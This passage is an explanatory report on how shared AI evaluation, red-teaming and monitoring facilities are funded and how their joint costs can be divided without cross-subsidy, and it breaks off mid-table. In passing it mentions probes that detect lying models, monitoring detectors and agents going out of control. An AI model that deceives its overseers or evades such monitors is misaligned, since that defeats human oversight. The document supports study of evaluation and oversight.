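# Funding and cost allocation for shared AI evaluation, red-teaming and monitoring facilities

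## What a shared evaluation facility is and how it can subsidise a developer

A shared AI evaluation facility is an organisation that uses its staff, computers, software and premises to test or observe the AI systems of more than one developer (a company that builds AI models). Examples are the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. The field is small. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for licensed AI assessors, put it at a few dozen organisations worldwide. Developers use the results when they decide whether to release a new model. Who pays for the testing affects both competition between developers, because free testing is worth money, and how far anyone can trust the results.

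### Evaluation, red-teaming and monitoring

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Usually the tester gives the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyses its answers. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) includes both cheap and expensive kinds. A benchmark is a standard test on a fixed set of tasks, which anyone with access to the model can run in about an afternoon. In an uplift study, people attempt a task with the AI system's help, and researchers compare their results with a baseline such as internet access alone. Uplift studies cost more because they need volunteers, supervision and often a laboratory.

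Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a system fail or misbehave. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) cites a competition whose entrants found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI products. Results depend heavily on who does the attacking, so most of the cost of a good red team is staff pay.

Monitoring is the continuing observation of systems in use, including the collection of incident reports, which record cases where a system failed or somebody misused it. It is necessary because test results go out of date as developers change their models and the software around them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a sound finding can become misleading within days or weeks. An evaluation of one model has an obvious customer, but it is less clear who should pay for monitoring, because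 it is a continuing service and much of its value goes to people who never asked for it.

### What the facility consists of, and who runs it

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) lists the parts: computing to run the tests, access to the models, test sets, tools for running and scoring tests, and the funding and agreements that keep all this available over time. The list should also include staff, secure premises and incident records.

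The security a facility needs depends largely on how much access testers have to the model. With "black-box" access, they can only send inputs and read outputs, as a customer does. "White-box" access exposes the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, and anyone who copied them would have the product. Deeper testing therefore calls for guarded rooms, vetted staff and controls on copying. The Singapore AI Safety Institute describes an ideal arrangement, most of which engineers still have to build, in which the tester never sees the model's weights and the developer never learns exactly which tests the tester ran.

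Several kinds of organisation can run such a facility:

- A state institute is a government body with its own testers, such as the UK institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.
- In a public-private testing centre, government and companies both put in money or equipment, and companies bring their systems there.
- An industry consortium belongs to the developers themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has published guidance on good assessment practice, though guidance is a good deal cheaper than a testing laboratory.
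- A non-profit evaluator belongs to nobody. METR is one, and so is SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology.
- A licensed private assessor, or independent verification organisation, is a private body that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems. California passed a law in September 2026 that sets up such designations without obliging any developer to use them, according to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*.

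The money can come from taxes, philanthropy or the companies. Companies can contribute in several ways. A user fee is a charge for a specific service, paid by whoever receives it. A levy is compulsory for a whole class of companies, whether or not they use the service that year. In-kind credits are free model use or computing in place of cash.

The organisation that runs a facility may not be the one that pays for it or writes its tests. A state institute can charge fees, and a non-profit can rely on credits. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes evaluations developed by government alone, by government with contractors, by outside groups on grants, and by the AI companies themselves. A state institute could therefore run a test that a developer designed.

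### Fixed, marginal and joint costs

Suppose a facility tests models for two developers, A and B. Its building, permanent staff and core test set cost £6 million a year, regardless of how many models it tests. Each model tested adds £0.3 million for computing and specialists' time. A sends six models a year and B sends two. A also requires a separately guarded server, which costs another £1 million a year.

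The £0.3 million is the marginal cost, the extra cost of one more test. The £6 million and the £1 million are fixed costs because neither changes with the number of tests. The £1 million for the server is plainly attributable to A. Only the £6 million is a joint cost, because it serves A and B at once and no invoice or timesheet could show how much of it belongs to each.

The total cost is £9.4 million. If the facility charges £0.3 million per test, it collects £2.4 million and taxpayers cover the remaining £7 million. At least £1 million of that is a subsidy to A. If the other £6 million is divided in proportion to the number of tests, A's share is £4.5 million and B's is £1.5 million. If it is divided equally, each share is £3 million. Economists have formal criteria that rule out some divisions as unfair, but arithmetic alone cannot determine which division to use.

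Test sets complicate this because they become less useful over time. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) model a test question's power to tell good systems from better ones as d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z), where θ is the question's difficulty, c is the capability of the best current systems, and z, between 0 and 1, measures how far the question has leaked to developers or into training data. The function φ peaks at zero, so a question is most useful when its difficulty matches the best systems. As c rises, the old questions stop distinguishing between the best systems, and somebody has to write harder ones. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of a question rises at an increasing rate with its difficulty, since few people can write the hardest. The assumption is reasonable, though their supporting evidence, on the pay of expert evaluators, comes from a single platform, micro1.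 The developer with the most capable model makes the test set obsolete for everybody and, if the assumption holds, more expensive to replace, but under a flat per-test fee it pays no more per test than the others.

### Four ways a benefit can reach a developer

A developer receives a hidden subsidy when others bear a cost it would normally bear and no budget records the benefit as aid. This can happen in a testing facility in four ways.

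A facility subsidises a developer when it provides a free evaluation that the developer would otherwise have bought. Developers already pay for some outside evaluations, and a law can require them to buy others. Illinois, for example, will require large developers of the most advanced models to undergo a yearly independent audit from 2028. A free equivalent would save them the price of that audit.

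A facility can subsidise a developer by giving it free computing, because some tests need a great deal of computing and the processors that run them can also train a model. Adan and colleagues record that Lelapa AI, a South African company, trained its InkubaLM model and benchmarked it on the same eight high-end processors, which Microsoft supplied through free cloud credits. Microsoft is a private donor, but a public testing centre that lent out its machines would have the same difficulty telling testing from training. Free computing matters most to small firms. A few weeks on a public cluster would make little difference to a leading developer, since Brundage and colleagues point out that outside assessors generally work with a fraction of the computing such companies have.

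**Know-how.** Developers test, fix what they find and test again before they release a model, so an outside specialist who finds a fault that the company's own staff missed is giving it engineering advice. *Data-Centric Governance* (2023), which argues for independent "evaluation authorities", says that testing by outsiders protects developers from their own biases and leads to better products. This benefit is why a rival still waiting for its turn might object. According to Brundage and colleagues, companies also often decline to guarantee that they will not train on the material evaluators send through their models. A company tested early could then train on questions that taxpayers paid for.

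A favourable finding from a public body, or from an assessor with a public licence, helps a developer sell its product. The Singapore AI Safety Institute expects outside evaluation to support purchasing decisions and raise public trust. *Data-Centric Governance* adds that an authority's stamp of approval can serve as evidence of due diligence in a lawsuit. In May 2026 Connecticut passed a similar measure, a pilot scheme under which companies that pass verification can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases. Kalkar and colleagues would limit the effect of approval by tying each finding to one version of a system and one use, so that a company could not advertise it as a verdict on its whole brand.

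A facility can bill developers for testing and computing because these have market prices. Bug reports and a government's good opinion have no market price, and they also depend on which developers get tested. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described OpenAI and Anthropic as having ongoing relationships with outside evaluators and government institutes, and Meta, Mistral and xAI as more variable. If a facility has room for only a few models, the companies it admits gain an advantage over those it leaves out, even if it charges everyone the same.

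### When the developer supports the assessor

Developers also subsidise evaluators. Testing a commercial model means running it thousands of times, which can be expensive at list price, so developers often let evaluators use their models for free. This costs the developer less than the list price, since it pays only for running the machines, but free use may determine whether the test happens.

METR takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, but it gets access to their products without paying for all the computing it uses. To its credit, METR disclosed that this, together with its work on unreleased models, gives it an incentive to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies". An evaluator can therefore have a conflict of interest even if it receives no cash from developers.

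Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as money that the evaluator controls for the funded period, and provider credits as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the provider can withdraw them. They examined twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. One, a safety benchmark called Uhura, assessed OpenAI and Anthropic models with the help of free OpenAI credits, and several of its co-authors worked for a model provider. IrokoBench, a language benchmark, depended on five separate short-term sources of support. Only two projects reached high independence, and neither relied on a provider's credits. One used a foundation grant, and the other used its institution's own hardware with some rented cloud computing. The sample is small, and Adan and colleagues concede that the link between funding and independence is partly built into their definitions, since they count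 the ability to repeat a test as part of independence. Still, an evaluator whose credits expire cannot check the next version of the model, which would be a weakness even if the provider never considered using the credits as leverage.

Access to a model can work like funding. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test the model Astra before its release, but SecureBio got four. According to the voluntary standard SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty.

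### The dilemma over who pays

Put these pieces together and every obvious payer brings a problem.

Public funding risks subsidising developers by any of the four routes above. The companies involved are not short of money, so taxpayers may reasonably ask why they should pay for quality control on those companies' products. If the state pays for one company's testing and not another's, competitors also have grounds for complaint, and in the European Union those grounds may be legal.

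The company under assessment usually chooses and pays the assessor, which gives an assessor that wants to be hired again a reason to be lenient. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that did not get a top rating for its securities from one agency could take them to another. The conflict of interest is worse if the assessor also sells the developer something else. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) considers firms that supply a developer with training data and also rank its models. Such a firm has an incentive to design tests that favour its client's strengths, at the expense of smaller developers who cannot afford to be clients.

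When rival developers fund a facility jointly, each company has less influence over it, but competitors have to work together. To schedule tests, they may have to reveal what they are about to release and when. They could also collude on a standard low enough that none of them has to spend more on safety, or set membership fees and test requirements that suit themselves and keep newcomers out.

Philanthropy has let some non-profits avoid these problems, but it is hard to sustain. All twelve of the African projects ran on time-limited resources, and a two-year grant cannot support monitoring that has to continue for ten years. Donors also have views about which AI risks matter, and an assessor that depends on them may come to share those views.

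Much of the trouble in the developer-pays case comes from the developer choosing the assessor, and payment can be separated from that choice. Kalkar and colleagues would make companies pay into a pooled fund whose administrator selects and pays the assessors, with no company on its governing body. This weakens the assessors' incentive to please the companies they assess. It leaves open how much each company should pay, so the £6 million in the example above would still have to be divided.

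### Work that benefits everybody

Subsidy is less of a concern when everyone can use a facility's work. If the facility publishes a better method for testing whether a model helps with cyberattacks, or a warning that a certain kind of attack gets past the safeguards of most chatbots, every developer can use it, and so can universities, customers and foreign governments. Use by one of them leaves no less for the others. Large developers may benefit more from a published method because they have more models to test, but the funding doesn't single them out, so taxes can pay for this work without distorting the market.

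A positive argument for public money is that private producers will spend too little on tests. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a private producer captures only a fraction α of the value that valid tests create for society. It stops spending when α times the value of a further improvement equals its cost. If α is one fifth, the producer stops when another pound of spending would still create five pounds of benefit to society.

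The test questions are a harder case, because a developer can train a model on published questions and get a high score that is weak evidence about the model. Esposito and Zhang therefore want the procedures open and the live questions secret, with public or quasi-public funding for both. But a secret question set is useful only to the companies that the facility tests with it, so the problem of dividing a joint cost among particular firms returns.

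The open work need not be publicly funded. In Kalkar and colleagues' design, the companies' compulsory payments also cover shared methods and public reporting. They argue that the companies should pay because they create the risks and profit from the products.

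## What evaluations cost and who pays for them now

Running one AI model through one test can cost less than $10 or more than $20,000, excluding salaries. Published figures for these running costs are fairly good, but those for staff, secure premises and monitoring are much poorer. Some organisations that pay for evaluation disclose more about their contributions than others.

### The running cost of one evaluation

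Most published evaluation prices are for tests of agents. An agent is an AI model inside software, often called a scaffold, that lets it act over many steps by reading files, running commands, looking at the results and trying again. Developers charge for their models by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word, and an agent uses far more tokens than a model that answers a question once.

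The team behind *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026) put nine models through nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000. That is less than $2 an attempt, or roughly $500 for one model on one benchmark, but the average hides a very wide spread. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model-sharing website Hugging Face, lists costs for one evaluation of one model or agent, with rented processors at $1.50 to $2.50 an hour. Some of them are:

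| Benchmark | What one evaluation covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software problems | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | a set of general-assistant tasks | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| HELM (2022) | 42 scenarios for a language model, with no agent | $85 to $10,926 |
| MLE-Bench | 75 machine-learning competitions, one attempt at each | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | replication of 20 research papers | about $9,500 |

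Much of the spread within a row comes from the developers' price lists. The article compares Claude Opus 4.1, at $15 per million input tokens, with Gemini 2.0 Flash, at $0.10. Both models are old by now, but the company under test still sets much of the price of the test, and an evaluator that pays list price is its customer. The choice of scaffold also affects the cost. On GAIA, one agent cost $2,828 and got 28.5% of the tasks right, while another cost $1,686 and got 57.6%. A developer that had to pay for its own test could reasonably object if the facility's staff picked the first agent.

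The same problem appears in *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which tested models on long research and development tasks with three attempts at each. The average cost of a task ranged from $3.90 for the cheapest model to $89.90 for Opus 4.7, which also had the best score, 0.790. GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 at $16.50. These figures exclude the discount that developers give on text their models have already processed, so a tester who used it would pay less. Still, if a facility billed each developer for the cost of running its model, Anthropic would pay about five times as much as OpenAI for the same test, and most of that money would go back to Anthropic as charges for using its model.

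None of these prices includes the labour of building and marking the tests. People had to write the 8,316 criteria that PaperBench uses to mark agents. For RE-Bench, METR's test of research engineering, human experts made 71 attempts at the tasks to provide a comparison for the models. The builders bear these costs once, but marking can be a recurring cost. In a mathematics project called First Proof, thirty expert referees reviewed 39 submissions from AI systems, with two or three referees on each, and the organisers would need to repeat that work for every new system.

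### Longer tasks and more repeats

The cost of running a benchmark is T × k × c, where T is the number of tasks, k is the number of attempts at each task, and c is the average cost of an attempt. Both k and c have risen in recent tests.

Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, published unusually full accounts of one evaluation. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five models 68 unsolved conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and required proofs that a computer can check. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. Testing a model that reached the spending limit on every conjecture would cost $20,400 (68 × $300). GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures and the other four models solved none.

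The cost of a successful attempt grew roughly in proportion to the time it took, and nearly all of them cost between $14 and $22 per hour of working time. The cheapest took 5 hours and cost $47. The most expensive, a later attempt with a larger budget, took 84 hours and cost $1,384.

Epoch then gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different configurations, and it eventually solved five of the conjectures. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, more than ten times as much as the initial attempts, for three extra solutions. The model solved one of those three in two attempts out of four, and each of the others in one attempt out of three. Adamczewski and Bloom do not count these results as benchmark scores, because the procedure did not treat every conjecture alike. Safety testing may need something closer to this expensive procedure, though, because a tester who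 wants to know whether a model can ever help someone make a weapon has to consider an ability that shows up one time in three.

Anyone who tests a model before release may not know what it will cost to run. OpenAI had not yet published GPT-6 Astra's prices when Epoch ran the benchmark, so Epoch's software used those of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. Attempts that should have stopped at $300 actually cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom put the benchmark run at roughly $20,000, which matches 68 attempts at the intended limit. At the actual prices, the 65 or so attempts that ran out of budget would have cost more than $35,000 on their own. A facility that had agreed to a fixed fee in advance would have had to pay the difference.

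These questions also lose their usefulness quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's own page, reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October 2026, two months after the launch. Many of those solutions came from a single release of more than 700 proofs by OpenAI, one of the companies whose models Epoch tests. Epoch plans to drop solved conjectures when it compares models whose training data might contain the answers. This is the leakage in Esposito and Zhang's model. Unless Epoch pays for new questions, it will have fewer to use and its comparisons will be less precise.

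Even when test questions don't need replacing, testers may have to pay for repeated runs because scores vary from one run to the next. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) examines this variation in coding agents. On the task it covers, a tester would need about 21 runs of each model to detect an upgrade from one model to the next, and between 39 and 113 runs to tell the agents apart. The required number rises with the square of the ratio between the random spread and the difference one wants to detect, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. At $89.90 an attempt, the price of the most expensive model in *Beyond Final Scores*, 113 runs of one agent on one task would cost just over $10,000. Not every evaluation needs this many runs, because a test with many tasks and a few attempts at each can still give a fair picture of average ability.

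The Hugging Face article uses a smaller multiplier, estimating that the leaderboard's $40,000 exercise would cost about $320,000 with eight attempts instead of one. According to the article, the extra attempts are worth paying for because a single run can make an agent look much more dependable to a buyer than it is. On one customer-service benchmark, success fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when researchers required the agent to be consistent over eight runs.

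Testers can cut some of the cost, but the most realistic tests are the hardest to make cheaper. *EarlyEval* (2026) estimates that a single pass of SWE-bench Verified, one of the cheaper coding benchmarks per task, costs several hundred dollars. It describes a method that saves money by predicting how an attempt will end so that the tester can stop it early. For simple question-and-answer tests, researchers have cut computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept nearly the same ranking of models. The Hugging Face article reports a reduction of only 2 to 3.5 times for agent tests, and almost none for tests in which the agent has to train a model.

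Duplicated testing also adds to the bill. A developer runs a benchmark, then a university, an auditor and perhaps a journalist each run it again, and all pay list price. The article recommends a shared format for results so that later testers can build on earlier ones. It was written by people who use that format, which a group called the EvalEval Coalition made, so they have an interest in its success. But the sums involved are small. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs donors' money, gave the coalition $63,000 for a public dashboard of results. The US government's AI centre has adopted the coalition's format. Independent evaluation still requires some duplication, because an evaluator who relies on a developer's own logs has not checked them.

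### Trading money for access

An evaluator can pay for queries and computing, but only the developer can grant access to a model's internals. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how far one of these can substitute for another. They simulated the auditor with a "probe", a small neural network trained to carry out an audit, and varied which parts of the model's internal computation it had access to, how many queries it could make, and how many parameters (adjustable numbers) it had. They ran each combination 64 times with different random starting points. They reported the results in queries and parameters and did not give prices.

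In one fairness audit, a probe had to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, |E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0]|, where f(x) is the prediction and A marks the group. The researchers built 1,650 small models for this and allowed 4 to 100 queries per estimate. Enlarging the probe cut its average error by 0.02 to 0.10. With a probe of at least 10,000 parameters, extra queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. One would expect this, since the gap is a difference between average outputs, which queries reveal.

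The result was quite different when the probe had to catch a dishonest developer, who sometimes answered a query with the model's response to some other input. Performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random dishonest answer above a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. With access only to the model's final yes-or-no prediction, the probe stayed at about 0.5 however many queries or parameters it had. Access to the raw score behind the prediction raised AUROC by 0.08 on average, the internal layer nearest the output raised it by 0.06, and the layer nearest the input raised it by 0.05. More queries helped only up to about 100 per model.

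The researchers also trained probes to detect lies in the output of four large language models. With 3,000 transcripts and no access to the models' internals, the probes scored 0.90. With 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer, they scored 0.92, and with 3,000 transcripts and access to one layer, they scored 0.98. Access to deeper layers added almost nothing.

In the lie-detection audit, one layer of access helped more than a thirtyfold increase in transcripts. A developer that refuses this access shifts a cost to whoever pays for the evaluator's queries, and in the manipulation audit no budget would have made up for the refusal. The cost of equal scrutiny also differs between developers. Using only the text of the replies, the probe scored 0.78 on a model from the French company Mistral and 0.91 on Google's Gemma, so a facility that spent the same amount on each would have examined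 the Mistral model less well.

The experiment was much simpler than a real audit. The largest probe had 200,000 parameters, so its computing cost was trivial, and the researchers knew the right answers in advance. The lie detectors averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but only 0.67 on new kinds, so an evaluator that used them would have to keep paying for labelled examples as new kinds of deception appeared.

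### Monitoring

Good public figures on the cost of monitoring are hard to find, including what developers spend on it. This is partly because the cost depends on how heavily people use each system.

The computing may be cheap for the developer, because a detector like those in the lie-detection experiment reads internal values that the model produces anyway. But people have to check its alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service handles ten million conversations a day and its detector wrongly flags one in a thousand. If each of the 10,000 false alarms takes three minutes to check, that is 500 hours of work a day, enough to occupy about seventy people full-time. An outside body monitoring the same service would need as many people and a secure feed of private conversations.

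The nearest public figures are for responding to incidents. According to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), the UK government's 2026 Budget set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate cases where AI agents go out of control, and £70 million for a centre that looks for weaknesses in the country's computer systems. Neither body will continuously monitor one company's models, but the £40 million still gives a rough idea of the scale of public spending on monitoring. Taxpayers will fund investigations of agents that belong to large private developers, unless the government later decides to charge those developers.

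### Who did the testing in 75 system cards

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card that describes the model's abilities, risks and test results. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study, traces every evaluation cited in 75 system cards to the organisation that carried it out and to that organisation's funders. Developers did 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves, which leaves about 166 by outsiders, or a little over two per card.

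The same outside evaluators work with multiple developers, and some developers fund organisations that help evaluate their models. Brundage and colleagues describe a small number of specialised private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, alongside a few government bodies, and say that developers participate voluntarily.

Outside evaluators get their money from the same small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. Some concentration was likely because so few organisations do this work, so the researchers compared the funding pattern with a random allocation and found that it was significantly more concentrated. These few funders therefore have a lot of influence over which outside tests exist, even if none of them ever tries to change a result.

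The study has two weaknesses as a guide to who pays. It counts evaluations rather than spending, so a benchmark run in an afternoon weighs as much as weeks of expert red-teaming. It also depends on what developers choose to cite and what evaluators choose to disclose, as the researchers acknowledge. Evaluators' own websites are incomplete. METR names many of its donors but gives no amounts, and some of its money comes through pooled funds, which combine many people's gifts. Epoch AI gives amounts for most large donations, but it leaves out donations below $70,000, may leave out contracts below $30,000, and publishes no prices for the contracts it does list. Neither organisation gives a monetary value in its accounts for free tokens from developers. The true share of evaluation that developers support is therefore probably higher than the visible one.

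The 68% is also an average across subjects. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* compares 186 reports by developers with 248 outside sources on subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. Developers' reporting on these subjects is sparse, often superficial, and declining in areas such as environmental impact. Developers seem to pay most readily for tests that help them decide whether to release a model, and outsiders pay for much of the rest.

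### Government budgets

The UK AI Security Institute is the best-funded public body that tests advanced models, according to a Bloomberg writer's column in Mint. The column mentions £240 million from the government in 2025 and an annual budget of about £66 million, which is probably a yearly share of the £240 million. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* describes the £240 million as part of £2 billion for the government's AI plan, and according to Highways Magazine the £2 billion covers the four financial years from 2026-27 to 2029-30. An even split would be £60 million a year, close to the column's annual figure.

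The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports an additional £120 million for the institute in the autumn of 2026, half as much again as the 2025 allocation, but gives no period for the spending. techUK, the trade association for British technology companies, had asked for the increase. Its *Budget Bytes* (2026) calls the increase "a welcome win" and praises the institute's technical expertise. The industry may have asked for more funding because it values public testing or because it prefers taxpayers to bear the cost.

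Running benchmarks costs little compared with these sums. Even at one dollar to the pound, £66 million would pay for more than 1,600 exercises the size of the $40,000 leaderboard. The institute also runs larger experiments, some with millions of agent steps, but most of its spending probably does not depend on how many models arrive in a given month. It has more than 100 technical staff, and the Bloomberg columnist reports that many of them took a pay cut to join. A private company would pay more to hire the same people, so the institute's budget understates the market cost of an equivalent service.

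The equivalent US agency gets about $10 million a year on the columnist's figures, less than a sixth of the British budget. Formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), it was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Doubts about its independence remain despite its public funding. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

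Governments also pay others to do evaluations. The UK institute announced a £5 million fund for outside researchers, with grants of up to £200,000 per project (SC Media UK, *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*), and METR lists the institute among its supporters. The European AI Office, the European Commission's body for overseeing advanced AI models, has a technical assistance contract with METR on the risk that people lose control of AI systems, and it hired Epoch AI for technical consultations in 2026. Neither METR nor Epoch AI publishes the value of its contract.

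### Whether governments charge developers, and what developers give them

The £240 million and the £120 million both come from general taxation, and nothing in the coverage of either sum suggests that developers pay fees. The UK institute is unlikely to charge them for now, because laboratories work with it voluntarily and can refuse to pay just as they can refuse testing. The institute has had early access to unreleased models, including Anthropic's Mythos, which Anthropic at first restricted because of its hacking abilities. In effect, companies provide access and the state provides specialist testing, and neither sets a price for its contribution. Each side would find it hard to buy what the other supplies.

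Developers are about to provide much more to another British public body. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, which includes a new laboratory. According to techUK, the initiative will also receive up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic. If the government uses all the credits, the two companies will have provided more than half of the initiative's nominal resources.

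The nominal value of the credits probably overstates what they cost the companies, as with any free model use. The companies may also gain more influence than that value suggests, because a laboratory that builds its methods around two companies' models will find it awkward to switch. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that Google DeepMind and the life-sciences company Basecamp Research will contribute expertise, and that the government has not yet given details of the laboratory's remit. So it is unclear whether the laboratory, whose main announced task is to detect and track biological threats, will use the credits to test the donors' models. But the same government runs the institute that tests OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and those companies will now be among the larger donors to the government's biosecurity work.

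### Donors and clients of the non-profit evaluators

The two non-profits that publish the most about their funding have opposite policies on taking money from AI companies. METR refuses money from these companies and their employees, so it relies mainly on donations from others. Its supporters include The Audacious Project, which gave it its first large grant, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and foundations such as The Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences. Its contract with the European AI Office provides a small part of its income.

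METR accepts free tokens from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, its partners in pilot risk assessments. METR describes the tokens as "significant" and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so they lower its general running costs, as an unrestricted grant would. Their value could be large. At list price, one thorough study of a single model, like Epoch's $220,000 of attempts on the Erdős conjectures, would take a noticeable share of a small non-profit's budget.

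Epoch AI accepts company money. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists paid or collaborative work with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. OpenAI contracted Epoch to develop the FrontierMath benchmark and, in 2026, to audit its data. Governments and investment firms are also clients. Epoch requires editorial independence over anything it publishes from this work. It also invests part of its reserves in semiconductor and AI shares, which gives it a modest financial interest in the industry it measures.

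Despite those contracts, Epoch relies mainly on donations. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving has given it about $47.8 million since 2022, roughly 96% by value of the listed donations with a stated amount. That includes a $22.7 million grant in October 2026, which is more than twice the yearly budget that the Bloomberg columnist gives for the US government's centre. Coefficient Giving also gave $600,000 specifically for computing in July 2026. The attempts on the Erdős conjectures would have used more than a third of that at list price.

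Each policy leaves the evaluator dependent in a different way. METR depends on companies for access and tokens, which they can stop supplying. Epoch has companies as clients and one donor that it would struggle to replace. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) note in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that outside evaluators have proposed minimum conditions covering access, pay that depends on results, and when an evaluator should step aside.

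Epoch is unusual in having a pricing rule aimed at the subsidy problem. It tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants do, so that it is not "inadvertently subsidising the work of our partners", and it spends any profit on its public research. This is a sensible safeguard, but it is based on market rates rather than Epoch's own costs. A consultant's rate covers the hours spent on a project plus a margin. It may not cover a client's share of the data, software and reputation that Epoch built up over several years with donors' money. These are joint costs, like a testing facility's permanent staff and core test set.

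## Dividing a shared cost without cross-subsidy

EU state-aid law, like Epoch AI's pricing rule, gives weight to market prices, but economists start from costs. In a 1975 article on pricing in public enterprises, Gerald Faulhaber defined cross-subsidy rigorously with two tests. Faulhaber (2005) reports in *Cross-Subsidy Analysis with More Than Two Services* that the article had become a standard citation for regulators, and that people often misunderstand and misapply the tests. An example with invented figures makes the mistakes easier to see.

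Three developers share a testing facility:

- S, a small developer, needs only a basic test bench, which costs £2 million a year.
- M needs the bench and a sandbox, a sealed computing environment where an AI agent can run programs without affecting anything outside. The two together cost £5 million.
- L needs the bench, the sandbox and a secure enclave, a guarded set of machines that can hold model weights. All three together cost £11 million.

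A facility equipped for L can serve M and S with no further equipment, so the total is £11 million.

### The stand-alone and incremental tests

Suppose the facility recovers its full cost from its users. Under the stand-alone test, no user or group of users should pay more than it would cost to serve them without the others. Under the incremental test, no user or group should pay less than the amount that serving them adds to the total. If c(G) is the lowest cost of serving a group G, N is the set of all users and xᵢ is the charge to user i, the two conditions for every group are:

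- Stand-alone: the sum of xᵢ over G ≤ c(G)
- Incremental: the sum of xᵢ over G ≥ c(N) − c(N without G)

An equal split fails both tests. Each developer would pay £3.67 million, although S could have its own bench for £2 million. S and M would together pay £7.33 million for equipment that would cost them £5 million without L, an overpayment of £2.33 million. L would add £6 million to the total but pay only £3.67 million, so it would underpay by the same amount.

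When charges add up to the total cost, any amount that some users pay above their stand-alone cost reduces what the others pay, leaving them short of their incremental cost by the same amount. Young (1985) notes in *Cost Allocation* that the two tests are therefore equivalent when users pay the full cost. According to *Tests for assessing cross subsidy in Australia* by the ACCC, Australia's competition regulator, the stand-alone test shows whether a service is the source of a cross-subsidy, and the incremental test shows whether it is the recipient.

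The equivalence holds only if the facility breaks even. *Subsidy-Free Pricing*, an entry in the Regulation Body of Knowledge (a reference work on utility regulation), says an overcharge implies a subsidy only if the supplier earns normal profits. If a private testing firm overcharges S and keeps the money, L gains nothing.

It is also easy to forget to check what groups of developers pay together. Suppose S pays £1.9 million, M pays £4 million and L pays £5.1 million. Each charge is below that developer's stand-alone cost, so a regulator who checked the three bills one at a time would approve them. But S and M together pay £5.9 million for £5 million of equipment, and L pays £0.9 million less than the cost it adds.

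The number of possible groups grows very quickly with the number of participants. Young describes a plan to share water costs among 18 Swedish municipalities, which would have required cost estimates for 262,143 possible groups if the engineers had not merged the municipalities into six units. A facility with 18 developers would have the same problem unless its costs were nested, as they are for S, M and L. *Cost allocation and airport problems* (Thomson, 2014) shows that when costs are nested, it is enough to check the groups in order of need. Here, that means checking that S pays no more than £2 million and that S and M together pay no more than £5 million.

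L's stand-alone cost is probably the hardest figure to estimate. A leading developer already has guarded machines for its own weights, so it might be able to arrange equivalent testing for much less than £11 million. If it could do so for £7 million, L's charge would have to be between £6 million and £7 million. If it could do so for £5 million, sharing the enclave would cost more than L arranging its own testing, and the case for sharing would have to rest on the independence of the testers.

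### The Shapley value and the airport problem

The tests set limits on the charges but do not fix them. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a method that gives a single answer. Imagine that the developers join the facility one at a time, and each pays whatever its arrival adds to the cost. The result depends on the order, so the method takes the average over all possible orders. For S, M and L there are six (in £ million):

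| Order of arrival | S pays | M pays | L pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, M, L | 2 | 3 | 6 |
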